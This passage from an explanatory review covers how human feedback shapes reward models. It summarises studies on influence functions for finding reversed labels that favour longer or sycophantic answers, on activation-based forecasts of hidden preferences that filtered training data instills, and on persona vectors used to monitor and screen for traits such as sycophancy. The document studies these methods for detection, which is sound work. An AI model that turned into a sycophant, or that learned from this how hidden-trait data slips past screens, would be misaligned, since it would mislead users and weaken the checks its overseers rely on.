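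Better understanding didn't clearly produce better radio stations. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the music, and people's scores at the end of the study didn't predict their satisfaction. People whose understanding improved most were more likely to say that adjusting the system had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. Improvement was about as weakly linked to satisfaction, and that link narrowly missed significance. People who were enjoying the service may also have paid more attention to how it responded, so enjoyment may have led to better understanding rather than the reverse.

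The limits of the catalogue may have made the benefit look smaller than it was. It held about 5,300 artists, and some listeners complained that it lacked the music they wanted, which no feedback could make the system play. The extra explanation had no obvious drawbacks. People who received it found the task no more demanding, and 22 of 30 ended the study more confident with computers, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't receive it.

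The radio service learned from one listener at a time, and its controls had visible names. An annotator given a similar lesson on the Bradley–Terry formula might still not know which features the reward model will use or what other annotators have chosen.

### Estimating the effect of one label

Influence functions could supply some of that missing information. They estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

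For example, a reward model might have a single weight, for length, and be trained on 100 pairs in which the longer answer won 80 times. Its weight would be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An extra vote for a longer answer pushes the weight up with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing this by 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, which measures how strongly the existing labels hold the weight in place, gives an estimated increase of 0.0125. The model gives the shorter answer only a 0.2 probability of winning, so an extra vote for it pushes with a strength of 0.8 and lowers the weight by an estimated 0.8 / 16 = 0.05. Retraining with the extra vote would raise the weight by 0.012 or lower it by 0.049, so estimating the change without retraining works well here.

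A developer then needs a test set to decide whether a change is good or bad. If the shorter answer is better in each test pair, the extra vote for a longer answer raises the error and counts as harmful, but the same vote would count as helpful with a test set that favours long answers.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The calculation involves 42 million adjustable numbers instead of one, so they compressed each label's push to a small fraction of its size. For 100,000 labels, the compression took about 11 hours, and computing every label's influence then took a minute and a half.

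The researchers tested whether the estimates could find bad labels by taking 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons and reversing some of them to favour longer or more sycophantic answers. When one reversed label and one untouched label were picked at random, the reversed one had the more harmful score about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical methods scored about 60%.

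They then looked for mistakes in the original labels. Reviewers examined the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful on a test set of concise answers, and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to check again. But the reviewers agreed with 38 of the 100 flagged labels and called the other 15 ties, so a system that told annotators their flagged labels were mistakes would often have blamed them unfairly.

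Min and colleagues also suggest showing influence scores to annotators to help them label more like experts. They tested this with a simulated annotator that gave the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity when judging answers. A program adjusted the weights by comparing the labels that helped the reward model on an expert's test set with those that hurt it. The annotator's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

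No person saw a score in that experiment. The simulated annotator learned from the scores of more than 8,000 labels at once, while a human annotator could look at only a handful and would have to guess what they had in common. Min and colleagues call for experiments with people. Showing raters the scores would also give those who wanted to exaggerate much of the information they needed to do so.

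### Reading the effect of a dataset before training

Influence functions need a trained reward model. Other methods try to forecast the effect of training data before a model learns from it. They use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run a dataset through a model that hasn't yet been trained on it and average the activations. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the model now names the panda as its favourite animal, they predict that training on the data will produce the same preference. In one test, they used datasets from which people and language models had removed anything that seemed related to the preference the data would teach.

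| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases, while keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of them. But it greatly underestimated the effect in the Reagan case, and in the New York case it predicted a rise in a preference that almost vanished. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer who didn't yet know the outcome might not know which multiple to trust. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of training. It predicts the effect of whole datasets of examples to imitate, and the researchers leave single examples to future work, so a rater can't yet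 use it to predict what one label will do.

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Lambert explains that researchers find one by averaging the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtracting one average from the other. Developers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie in that direction. They can also screen training data by taking the same measurement on each example and inspecting those with the highest values, on the assumption that training on them will push the model in that direction.

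That assumption needs checking for each trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* trained 24 copies of a model, each toward a different trait, and measured how their activations shifted. Copies trained toward opposite traits did not shift in opposite directions, largely because about half of every shift came from fine-tuning in general. The traits that occurred together in the models' behaviour only partly matched those that occurred together in their activations. These shifts are not persona vectors, but they suggest that a screen could confuse the effect of one trait with the effect of fine-tuning in general.

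Ordinary people have tried a tool based on persona vectors, though not as raters. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked online participants to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some participants saw a circular chart of the personality their instructions were predicted to produce, which the researchers calculated from the model's activations. Participants' expectations differed from the calculated values for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The calculated values were also predictions, so some of the errors may have been in the chart.

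The chart made people trust the chatbot more, but it didn't change how they revised their instructions. As with the film profiles, people welcomed the information but didn't get measurably better results from it. The extra trust may not be a benefit if people haven't used the warning to fix anything, because they may watch the chatbot less closely.
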